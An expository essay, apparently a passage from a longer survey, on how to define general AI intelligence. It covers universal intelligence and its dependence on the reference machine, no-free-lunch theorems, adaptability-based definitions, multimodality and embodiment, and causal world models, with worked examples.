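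The choice of machine can greatly affect Υ, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. One machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. A few hundred extra bits make little difference to the complexity of a file with billions of bits, but they can change Υ greatly because it uses complexity as an exponent. The three-bit changes in the example multiplied one weight by eight and divided the other by eight, and a ten-bit change would alter a weight by a factor of more than a thousand.

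Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be severe if the choice of machine is unrestricted. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible Υ if it and the test use the same reference machine.

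If the test uses a different machine, AIXI may do terribly. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99% of the total. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

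They can also give a foolish agent a high score. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a given policy, and gives no further reward once the agent deviates. With enough weight on this environment, the policy scores almost as high as any policy can. This works for every policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

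The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The results therefore don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank a person and a chatbot differently. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude the contrived machines. Allowing only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard machine. So although the definition of universal intelligence doesn't refer to humans, a person still has to decide which environments count as simple.

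### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

LeCun's supporters also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) states the version for learning, which is that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged equally over every possible pattern they might have to learn. An algorithm that does better than average on some patterns must do worse on others.

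Suppose, for example, that a lamp is either on or off each day, and a learner sees it for three days and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day histories. Whatever happened on the first three days, exactly two histories fit, one with the lamp on for the fourth day and one with it off. The rule "same as yesterday" is therefore right in 8 of the 16 histories, and so is every other rule, including "the opposite of yesterday".

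This result depends on treating all 16 histories as equally likely. If the lamp has a 90% chance of staying as it was the day before, "same as yesterday" is right 90% of the time and "the opposite of yesterday" only 10%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this lamp.

The same assumption is behind the claim that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Take a picture of one million pixels, each black or white. There are 2^1,000,000 such pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to *that* power. Almost all of these ways follow no rule shorter than a list of the answer for each picture. A person couldn't learn a sorting without such a rule, but neither could any computer that fits in the universe. The counting argument is therefore correct, but it doesn't show a limit specific to humans.

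The world is much easier than this because it has regularities. Objects tend to stay where they are, and animals of one species resemble each other. A learner that expects simple regularities can do well on a huge range of problems that have them, and it loses only on problems where regularities are absent or misleading. Legg and Hutter use this reasoning to answer the no-free-lunch objection. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it averages equally over all problems, while their measure gives simple environments more weight. They allow that someone might find a different theorem limiting how well any computable agent could score.

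The theorems rule out a learner that makes no assumptions and still beats every other learner. Hassabis conceded this when he said that finite systems have to specialise. The theorems allow for a learner that is good at nearly everything worth learning, but they don't show whether people come close to that.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. They say that a useful definition has to be feasible and internally consistent, and that people must be able to assess progress towards it. They argue that each of the well-known definitions they examine fails at least one of these requirements. They call the battery of ability tests from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it takes an educated adult as its model of generality, and they don't think adults are general. They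 reject Chollet's definition for the same reason, since Chollet himself describes human generality as limited. They judge universal intelligence infeasible, and they say nobody can assess progress towards the definition in OpenAI's charter because the list of tasks keeps growing.

The charge of inconsistency is largely about the word "general". Nobody who compares a machine with an educated adult thinks the adult can do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that a field's main goal needs accurate wording because a misleading goal can be too narrow. They have a point, since a definition built only on human tasks leaves out useful things that a machine could do and people can't.

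Their case against universal intelligence is weaker. Strong performance in every computable environment is impossible, they argue, because a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. But tasks can share a solution. A child who has learned long addition can do infinitely many different sums without learning each one separately. Legg and Hutter also define a scale and not a pass mark, so an agent can have a respectable score while failing in most complex environments. (Goldfeder and colleagues quote them as calling human intelligence "far too limited". Legg and Hutter actually used those words about the view that machines are intelligent only when they resemble people.)

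The practical argument for specialisation is better. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks have something in common, but can make it worse at each task if they compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes with a design and training data chosen for that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match one built only for proteins, unless it specialised internally.

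Some large models already send each input to a specialised part of the network, and an engineer could put a system specialised in proteins and another specialised in laundry behind a single interface. Someone who judges systems by what they can do would call the combination broader than either part. So specialisation may be the best way to build a general system.

SAI is an intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Progress is measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks, not by how many it can already perform. LeCun has continued to emphasize this, and The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

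SAI is meant to replace generality, but its definition covers every task that humans can do and some that they can't, so it is broader in scope than human-level AGI. It is easier to meet in that a system only has to be able to learn the tasks, but harder in that the system must end up better than people at all of them. The change from performing tasks to learning them is a real change, but the new name seems less important.

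The measure also needs more detail before anyone could use it. If one system learns chess in an hour and tax law in a month, and another does the reverse, which one adapts faster depends on how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility", but don't say what utility is or who decides. Their proposal has much the same problem as universal intelligence, which is how to weight the tasks.

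### General over which tasks?

Majumdar argued in January 2026 that this problem affects every definition. On this view, a system can be general only relative to a particular distribution of tasks, meaning a list of possible tasks with a probability for each. A claim that a system is an AGI has to specify this distribution, how to score performance, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use.

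Majumdar's breadth condition adds a distribution to the threshold p(t) ≥ θ for performance on a task. If a tester draws tasks at random from a distribution D, a general system must satisfy

probability that p(t) ≥ θ is at least 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure rate that the definition allows. Majumdar has eight further conditions, including learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks and giving accurate estimates of confidence.

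By the first theorem, the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof is almost trivial. One distribution contains only a task that the system does well, and the other contains only a task that it does badly. This shows that the verdict *can* change, but not that it would differ between two sensible distributions, such as the jobs in France and the jobs in Canada.

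Majumdar's next theorem concerns small changes in the distribution, and the paper overstates it. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small shifts can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, but the theorem covers only shifts larger than the allowed failure rate. Suppose a definition allows 5% failures and a system fails 2% of the time. If a fraction η of the tasks gives way to tasks that the system always fails, its new failure rate is

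(1 − η) × 2% + η.

This exceeds 5% only when η is more than about 3%, so a smaller shift does no harm. Only systems that barely qualify are fragile in the way Majumdar describes.

Majumdar shows that requiring success under every possible distribution of tasks, to avoid choosing one, amounts to judging a system by its worst task, because one of those distributions contains only that task. No human would pass, and neither would any system with even one serious weakness.

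Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. This limit is similar to Rice's theorem in computer science, which says that no program can settle interesting questions about the behaviour of all other programs. Testers can still estimate a particular system's failure rate, though not with certainty. If it fails 20 out of 1,000 tasks drawn at random, they can be fairly confident that its true failure rate is between 1% and 3%. This estimate holds only for the distribution of tasks they sampled.

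On this account, LeCun and Hassabis could both be right, because people are general across the problems that arise in human life but very limited across all possible problems. A definition that specifies its comparison group and tasks avoids Majumdar's objection that "human-level intelligence" is merely a sociological comparison. Nilsson's list of jobs was a crude distribution of this kind. A definition could also include useful tasks that no human can do, as long as it specified their weight.

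## Must a general system accept every kind of input?

The proposal that a general system must accept any kind of input combines three demands, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

- **The human senses now.** The system must already handle text, images and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues hold this view, since their battery gives 10 points each to visual and auditory processing. They deliberately leave out touch and motor skills, because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".
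- **Any data, once encoded.** The system only has to be able to learn from whatever data someone gives it in a suitable form. Hassabis's architecture that could learn anything computable fits this description. So does Legg and Hutter's measure, in which an observation is just a symbol and could come from a camera, a thermometer or a stock exchange.
- **A body.** The system must sense the world and act on it. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, call this the necessary next step towards AGI. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes a similar case in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025).

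A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way by bumping into furniture has a body but can't read or listen, while a chatbot can handle text, pictures and speech without a body. An untrained neural network may be able to learn from almost any data, but it can't yet do anything with it.

### Why the senses might matter

Much of what people do well depends on perception. A nurse notices that a patient looks worse than yesterday, and a mechanic hears that a bearing is about to fail. Even office work involves charts, diagrams and crowded screens. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that poor visual reasoning limits AI systems' ability to use complicated software. In their 2025 test, visual reasoning and searching a complex image, such as a maze, were worth 3 points together, and GPT-5 got none of them.

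Having several senses also helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose that either a dog or a cat is in the next garden, with equal probability. A camera identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time, a microphone does too, and their errors are independent. If both indicate a dog, the probability that it is a dog is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%.

If the writer of a caption had seen only the camera's picture, the caption would add less than the microphone does, because whatever made the picture misleading could have misled the writer too. A system that learns about the world only from text therefore depends on what other people noticed and thought worth writing down. This is a good reason to want more than one source of information, but not a reason to require sight or hearing in particular.

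### One network for many kinds of data

Engineers have made a lot of progress toward building systems that can learn from any data. In 2021 DeepMind published the Perceiver, a neural network that made few assumptions about its input. It treated the input as a long list of numbers tagged with their positions, whereas most image networks of the time were designed around the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The Perceiver repeatedly drew information from this list into a much smaller internal summary. The same basic design worked for images, sound, video and three-dimensional shapes, although DeepMind trained it separately for different tasks.

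DeepMind's Gato, which followed in 2022, used a single set of weights for every task. Its developers converted text, images, button presses and robot-arm movements into tokens, and trained the network largely on demonstrations by expert systems. Gato had about 1.2 billion weights and could attempt 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, playing Atari games and stacking blocks. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them. That breadth is impressive, but half an expert's score is a low standard, so a system can accept many kinds of input and still be mediocre at most of what it does.

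### Do text and images teach the same things?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever data they learn from. If so, it may not matter much which senses a system has. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. The hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as shadows of reality in the same way.

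A network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Lists from a vision model and a language model aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the k other pictures that the vision model placed nearest. They then found the k captions that the language model placed nearest to that picture's caption, and counted how many of the two sets matched:

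alignment = average over all pairs of (number of shared neighbours / k).

With k = 10, two shared neighbours would give a score of 0.2. Identical arrangements would score 1, and unrelated ones would score about 0.01 on a set of 1,024 pairs.

Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

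They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn to treat two things as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 10% of recorded moments and occur together in 5%. The formula gives log(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1)) = log 5. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so both networks learn the same similarity.

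Real pictures and descriptions don't match this neatly. Thousands of different photographs fit the words "a dog in a park", and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that convergence may extend only to the information the two kinds of data share.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the agreement depended on the small number of pictures. In a set of 1,024, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. For one such pair of models, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35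 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

Agreement between vision and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10 items. So the models group items into similar broad categories but arrange them differently within those categories. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Larger networks can also get higher similarity scores by chance, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). After a correction for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the items, so the remaining agreement was still coarse.

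*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the hypothesis. For each word, Murphy and Brostow found the change to a network's internal numbers that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find a rotation that lined up these changes in a text-only model with those in a model that accepts images. The rotation also lined up the changes for words they had left out. When they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from the text-only model, rotated it and added it to the second model's representation of a dog photograph, the second model answered "elephant". A similar method worked on image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

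This result is striking for a model trained without pictures of animals. It is still compatible with what Koepke and colleagues found, because an elephant and a dog belong to different broad categories. A network seems to learn from text roughly how the visible world is organised, but not all the details that a picture contains.

### Does learning to see improve anything else?

Huh and colleagues expected training on images to make language models better at language too. The blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* claims that this kind of benefit "has not been observed at all" and that adding vision often makes reasoning with text worse. It attributes this to captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture, and predicts that future systems will learn mainly from video and audio, which match each other naturally.

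Experiments in two 2026 papers partly support this complaint. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports that text helped models learn about images, while images had little effect on language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers from Meta and the University of Oxford kept the amount of image data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Visual understanding improved steadily in every category they tested. When they instead added captioned pictures to a fixed amount of text, language scores fell slightly. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the difference between captions and ordinary writing.

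Training on images helps models with some text tasks, especially spatial ones. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same amount of text but different amounts of image data. Average scores on 16 text tests were about the same, but the models trained on images were better at spatial reasoning problems posed entirely in words. However, a model trained on three tokens of image-and-text data for every ten of plain text needed an estimated 17% more computation to predict text as well as a text-only model.

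*More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched models trained with and without the content of the pictures. Their overall scores on 15 text tests were very close, although the models trained with that content did better at coding, commonsense reasoning and general understanding. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a cause, because removing a component that came from training on images made models worse at spatial problems in text but not at logic problems.

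The blog post's claim that there is no benefit is therefore wrong, but the benefit is small and mostly limited to certain tasks. Such a limited benefit weakens the argument that a general system needs vision to reason well about everything else. Supporters of requiring vision can still argue that seeing is itself something a general system should be able to do.

### A picture written as text

A model that accepts only text can still receive a picture if someone converts it into symbols. Here is a red cross on a black background:

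⬛🟥⬛
🟥🟥🟥
⬛🟥⬛

Here is the same picture with 0 for black and 2 for red:

0 2 0
2 2 2
0 2 0

The two versions contain the same information, because anyone who knows the code can turn one into the other. But some relationships are harder to find in the text. A language model receives the numbers as a sequence, 0 2 0 2 2 2 0 2 0, in which the top red square and the central one are three places apart even though they touch in the picture. In a grid 30 squares wide they would be 30 places apart, and the model would have to infer that they are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues similarly argue that writing out an image's pixel values preserves its information but loses the structure that makes images useful.

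The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are small coloured grids, which testers usually give to language models as numbers. GPT-5.5's high score on them therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well about visual patterns without receiving them as images, but not that it could recognise the same patterns in a photograph of a crumpled sheet of paper.

Photographs are also far larger. A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than 3 million numbers, three for each pixel. To avoid writing all of these out, Wu and colleagues cut pictures into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and give the network one token for each patch, so this photograph would become 1,024 tokens. Someone who judges systems by their capabilities has no reason to prefer one encoding over another if both make the system fast and accurate enough for the task.

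The requirement that a system can learn from any encoded data therefore excludes very little in principle. Like Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines, it becomes a useful test only if it limits how much time and data the system can use to learn a new kind of input.

### People who can't see or hear

People born blind or deaf are generally intelligent, which is a serious problem for any definition that requires human senses. The test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues weights its parts equally, so a system with no vision can't score above 90%. This figure is calculated from the published weights, and the real limit is lower because some points for working memory also depend on the senses.

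| What the system lacks | Points it can't earn | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10 for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory | 86% |
| Hearing | 10 for auditory processing, 2 for auditory working memory | 88% |
| Both | all of the above, and 2 for working memory across senses | 72% |

Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, so a machine with exactly the abilities of a brilliant blind lawyer would not qualify. It would also get no credit for recognising objects by touch, because their tests don't cover that ability.

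They could reply that the battery describes a typical set of human abilities and isn't meant for judging individual people. That is fair if the question is whether a machine can do everything a sighted, hearing adult can do. But it means a machine can fall short of this standard and still be as generally intelligent as many people.

The case of blind people fits better with requiring a system to be able to learn from new kinds of data. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. Huh and colleagues cite research on children born blind who, after gaining sight, quickly learned to connect what they saw with what they knew by touch. The children therefore had the ability to learn from visual data before they could see.

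These cases don't show that a mind can develop without any senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, notes that people sometimes mention Helen Keller in this debate, but she had touch, taste, smell and bodily sensations, and was not deaf and blind from birth. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense since birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never become able to think.

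### Can a system think without senses?

Chalmers nevertheless argues that thought without senses is possible in principle. He is responding to the argument that language models don't genuinely think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires them. Jacob Browning and LeCun make a version of this argument, writing that language models' common sense is "skin deep" because the models have no body or stable world.

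Chalmers rejects the second premise by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or even mental images. It might think only about arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers treats what is conceivable as possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't. One such reason would be that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

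A pure thinker could not fully grasp colour, pain or how to ride a bicycle, and Chalmers suspects that it would have only a mathematical idea of space. If it could also read and write, it could learn about particular people and things, such as Barack Obama or water, because the words it received would connect it indirectly to them. A text-only language model is in roughly this position if it can think at all, which Chalmers doesn't claim to have shown.

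The step from "conceivable" to "possible" is disputable, since people can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Still, the arithmetic example is convincing, and it is enough to refute the claim that all thought needs senses. A being that could think only about arithmetic would be very narrow, though. Chalmers's argument is about whether a system can think, so it removes one reason for requiring senses but doesn't show that a system without them could be *general*.

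Chalmers also expects a powerful text-only model to do about as well on text tasks as a multimodal one if both have the same information, with the text-only model receiving its pictures in written form. He is tentatively inclined to count processing these written pictures as a kind of sensing. If that is right, whether a system has senses depends partly on how people label its inputs.

### Does a general system need a body?

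Spiegel thinks that adding more kinds of input to a language model is the wrong approach to AGI. In Spiegel's view, a true AGI must be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot, preparing food or sweeping a floor. Spiegel argues that symbols can't fully represent these problems, although they can fully represent a game of Othello, which someone can play entirely with pen and paper.

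Spiegel suspects that language models get by on very elaborate rules about which words go together. A person knows that "the fridge is in the apple" is absurd because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject the sentence by learning a special rule about the words "fridge" and "apple", and with enough text it could learn a vast number of such rules without any idea of size. (Spiegel discusses a study of a network trained on Othello moves, which bears on whether language models contain models of the world.)

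Spiegel argues that joining a language model to a vision model wouldn't solve this, because each part has its own training and uses the shared representations in its own way, so the same concept could mean different things in different parts. Spiegel instead proposes one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. These systems could then develop specialised ways of processing each kind of data by interacting with the world.

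The objection to joining separate parts is partly out of date. Wu and colleagues trained their models on text and images together from the start, without a separate vision model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* supports Spiegel in one respect: training on both from early on worked better than adding vision later. Models that got vision later relied too much on what they had already learned from language. But the same study found that it helped to give text and images some separate layers as well as shared ones, so some built-in structure for each kind of data seems useful.

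The elephant experiment is also hard to explain with Spiegel's account of language models as collections of word rules. A model that knew only which words go together would still need those relationships to match how things look, and Murphy and Brostow found that they largely do. This suggests that rules about words can contain more information about the world than the fridge example implies, though it falls well short of showing that the model understands size or physics.

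Whether an AGI needs physical skills depends mainly on which tasks the definition includes. Nilsson's employment test included roofing and dishwashing, while Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills. Either choice is consistent, but no person could meet Spiegel's requirement that an AGI "must be general across all domains".

It can also be hard to tell whether a system fails at a physical task because it lacks intelligence or because it lacks a body. Suppose an AI watches through a camera while a novice repairs a car, and gives instructions good enough for the repair to succeed. The AI evidently knows how to repair the car, even though it can't hold a spanner. A body matters most for skills that depend on rapid feedback. Instructions would work much less well for surfing, for example, because much of the skill is adjusting to the board and the water faster than anyone could describe.

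Progress on those skills has been slower partly because data is scarce. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that robots were expensive and slow, which limited how much varied data researchers could collect. Spiegel doubts that enough data exists for systems to learn physical action as successfully as language models have learned language.

Paolo and colleagues argue that a body matters for learning as well as for physical work. They cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten moved the carousel by walking, while the other rode in it and saw the same things. Only the kitten that controlled its own movement developed normal vision. The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to act to develop normal vision, but it can't show that every possible learner does. Nor does it show that a system must keep its body once it has learned,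 and a person who becomes paralysed at forty is still generally intelligent.

Paolo and colleagues also use "embodied" more broadly than the word suggests. They don't require vision, and their examples include a router that senses the traffic on a telecommunications network, learns from it and controls where it goes. By that standard, a software agent without arms or legs could qualify if it kept learning from the results of its actions. Much of their argument is about this kind of learning, in which a system comes to understand what its actions cause instead of picking up correlations from data someone else collected.

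## Does coping with new situations require a causal model?

A correlation can hold in one hospital and fail in the next, even if the disease works the same way in both. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out what will change, which is impossible from the correlation alone. This is the main reason to think a general system needs a causal model.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best-known supporter of the idea. Pearl (2018) describes seven tasks as impossible for systems that learn only associations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) cite Pearl for the stronger claim that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, and then try to prove a similar claim.

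### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which a hospital can illustrate.

- **Seeing:** of the patients who had the treatment, how many recovered? This is P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x.
- **Doing:** if the hospital treated everyone, how many would recover? This is P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside.
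- **Imagining:** this patient had the treatment and recovered, but would she have recovered without it? Questions like this are counterfactuals.

A structural causal model can answer all three. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) defines it as a set of background variables, a set of observed variables, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each observed variable:

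vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).

Here paᵢ stands for the direct causes of vᵢ, and uᵢ for everything else that affects it. The hospital needs three such equations:

severity = f₁(u₁)

treatment = f₂(severity, u₂)

recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, u₃)

We assume that the three u's are independent. To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, we replace the equation for treatment with the value "treated" and keep the other two equations unchanged. This is different from selecting the treated patients in the records, because doctors chose those patients partly by severity.

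### A treatment that looks harmful

Half of the patients are severe. Doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 70% without it. For 1,000 patients, the records look like this:

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
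| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| **All** | **500** | **290 (58%)** | **500** | **310 (62%)** |

The treated patients did worse. But 80% of them were severe, compared with only 20% of the untreated patients, so the two percentages weight the groups differently:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

P(recovery | untreated) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%.

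If the hospital treated everyone, the treated group would contain the same mix of patients as the hospital, half severe and half mild. The same is true of the untreated group if it treated no one:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%.

The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, although in the raw records treated patients recover 4 points less often than untreated ones. A system that had learned only to predict recovery from whether a patient was treated would predict well as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way, but it would give bad advice about changing those choices.

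Even these figures don't determine whether the individual patient would have recovered without treatment. Suppose her case was severe. Perhaps 30% of severe patients recover with or without treatment, 20% recover only with it, and 50% don't recover at all. Then 30 of every 50 who recover with treatment would have recovered anyway, so her chance without it was 60%. Alternatively, perhaps 50% recover only with treatment, 30% recover only without it, and 20% don't recover at all. Then her chance without it was zero. Both possibilities give recovery rates of 50% with treatment and 30% without, so even a perfect experiment on severe patients couldn't distinguish between them.

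### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

The calculation of 70% and 50% relied on something that isn't in the table, namely that severity came before treatment. Suppose instead that doctors picked half of the patients at random for treatment and recorded severity afterwards, and that the treatment itself made the illness severe in 80% of cases, compared with 20% of cases without it. Every number in the table would be the same. But treating everyone would now give

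0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%,

and treating no one would give 62%, so the treatment really would be harmful. A million more patients wouldn't help, because both hospitals would go on producing the same table.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level, so observational data alone are almost never enough to determine what interventions would do. "Almost never" means that the causal models for which a lower level does determine a higher one have measure zero, as the theorem is stated in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024). Picking one of these models at random would be like picking a random number between 0 and 1 and getting exactly 0.5. Ibeling and Icard (2021)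 proved a similar result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a different mathematical definition of a negligible set.

The theorem applies only to conclusions drawn from data alone. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) explains that causal conclusions need extra assumptions. These can be quite ordinary. In the hospital example, it is enough to know that doctors judge severity before they decide on treatment and that nothing other than severity affects both treatment and recovery. A randomised trial would also work, because it is an intervention and so provides data from the second level.

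### Agents that cope with every shift

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that causal knowledge is hard to get, but not that an agent needs it. A system might cope with new conditions without it, for example by using a good rule of thumb. Richens and Everitt tried to rule this out.

They study an agent that makes a single decision in an environment whose variables cause one another. The agent may see some of these variables. Its score, or utility, depends on its decision and the environment, but its decision doesn't change the environment. A weather forecast, for example, can be right or wrong but doesn't affect the weather. They also assume that no single decision is best under all conditions. Without this assumption, an agent could do well by always making the same decision, without understanding its environment. In the hospital where severity comes first, "treat everyone" is the best rule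 whatever proportion of the patients is severely ill, and a doctor could follow it without knowing why it works.

Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is. The agent has to choose a new policy (a rule for making its decision) without any practice under the new conditions. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. For every change σ in a large family, the agent must satisfy

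expected utility of its policy under σ ≥ best possible expected utility under σ − δ,

where δ is the largest regret that the theorem allows. If the best possible score after some change is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, the agent has to score at least 0.85.

Richens and Everitt use a family of changes, or distribution shifts, that they call local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. It might fix a temperature at 20 degrees, add 5 degrees to whatever the temperature would have been, or turn every "yes" into a "no". The family also includes random mixtures, such as fixing the temperature with probability 0.3 and leaving it alone otherwise. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because they can be defined without assuming the causal structure that the proof is meant to recover.

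In the proof, a questioner recovers the causal model by asking the agent what it would do under different mixtures and noting where its decision switches. Suppose the decision is whether to carry an umbrella. The agent scores 1 for carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The questioner knows this scoring rule and wants to find p, the chance of rain if someone forces the air pressure to be low.

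The questioner tells the agent that with probability q someone will force the pressure low, and that otherwise someone will make sure the day is dry. The chance of rain is then q × p, so the best decision is to carry the umbrella when q × p is above 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then

p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The questioner has learned that low pressure brings an 80% chance of rain, without ever seeing the weather. (If p were below 0.5, the questioner would use a mixture with certain rain instead.) The same procedure might give 10% for high pressure, which would show that pressure affects rain. If someone moved a barometer needle by hand, the procedure would give the same chance of rain for every position, which would show that the needle has no effect. The questioner can then work backwards to the causes of the pressure, and then to their causes.

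If the agent is optimal, this procedure recovers the exact causal structure and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the procedure may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 small simulated environments and showed that it could recover causal models from agents' decisions.

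They conclude that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts "must have learned a causal model of the data generating process". This result is the best argument for including such a model in the definition of a general system. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to find a good policy after any of these shifts. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already taken a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge which patients are at risk without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the drug, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

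The conclusion applies only to variables that matter to the agent's task. An agent whose task depends only on rain doesn't need to model the traffic jams that rain causes, even though a change in the weather affects both.

### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models*, which Richens published with three colleagues the following year, changes the goal instead of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with some fixed probability. The agent can see the state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all the transition probabilities:

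P(next state is s′ | current state is s, action is a).

Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. So if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

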